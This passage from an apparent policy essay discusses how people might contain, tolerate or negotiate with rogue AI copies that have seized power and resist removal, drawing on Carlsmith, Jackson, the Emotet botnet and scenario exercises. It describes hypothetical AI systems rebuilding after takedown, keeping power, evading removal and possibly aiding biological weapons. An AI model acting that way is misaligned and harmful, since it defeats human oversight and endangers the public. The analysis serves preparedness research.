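Still, nobody has tried to contain an AI system that adapts as well as the scenario assumes. Emotet's operators were skilled criminals, but they took months to rebuild, and they wanted to make money from ordinary victims. A system with better hacking skills might rebuild in days. Limiting its scale could then require constant work by thousands of owners, some of whom would lose interest once the emergency seemed over.

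### Living with what people cannot remove

Carlsmith generally assumes that people will not let AI systems keep power they have taken. But he adds that people might be unable to remove such a system, or unwilling to make the sacrifices that removal would require. In that case, they might compromise with it or tolerate it, much as they tolerate online crime that the police can reduce but not end.

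Jackson similarly argues that damaging AI accidents may become a lasting part of life, so companies and countries will do better if they can withstand them and recover. He is writing mainly about AI that people have chosen to deploy, and rogue copies, unlike accidents, could try to defeat the measures people take against them. The same preparations would still help against a few rogue copies. Smith and colleagues' participants wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a secure way to communicate if the attacker controlled the telephone networks.

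Leaving a few copies running is reasonable only if the harm they could do is limited. Fraud by a hundred copies might do less harm than shutting down the networks they use. But even one copy that could help someone make a biological weapon would be intolerable, unless governments controlled the necessary materials or had good defences against the disease.

A compromise would also require someone to negotiate with. In Robot Insurgency, the agents never communicated, and participants said they needed to understand the agents' motives before trying to talk to them. If the copies acted independently, a promise from one might not bind the rest. People would also have to check that the system was keeping the agreement, which would be difficult if they still did not know where all its copies were.
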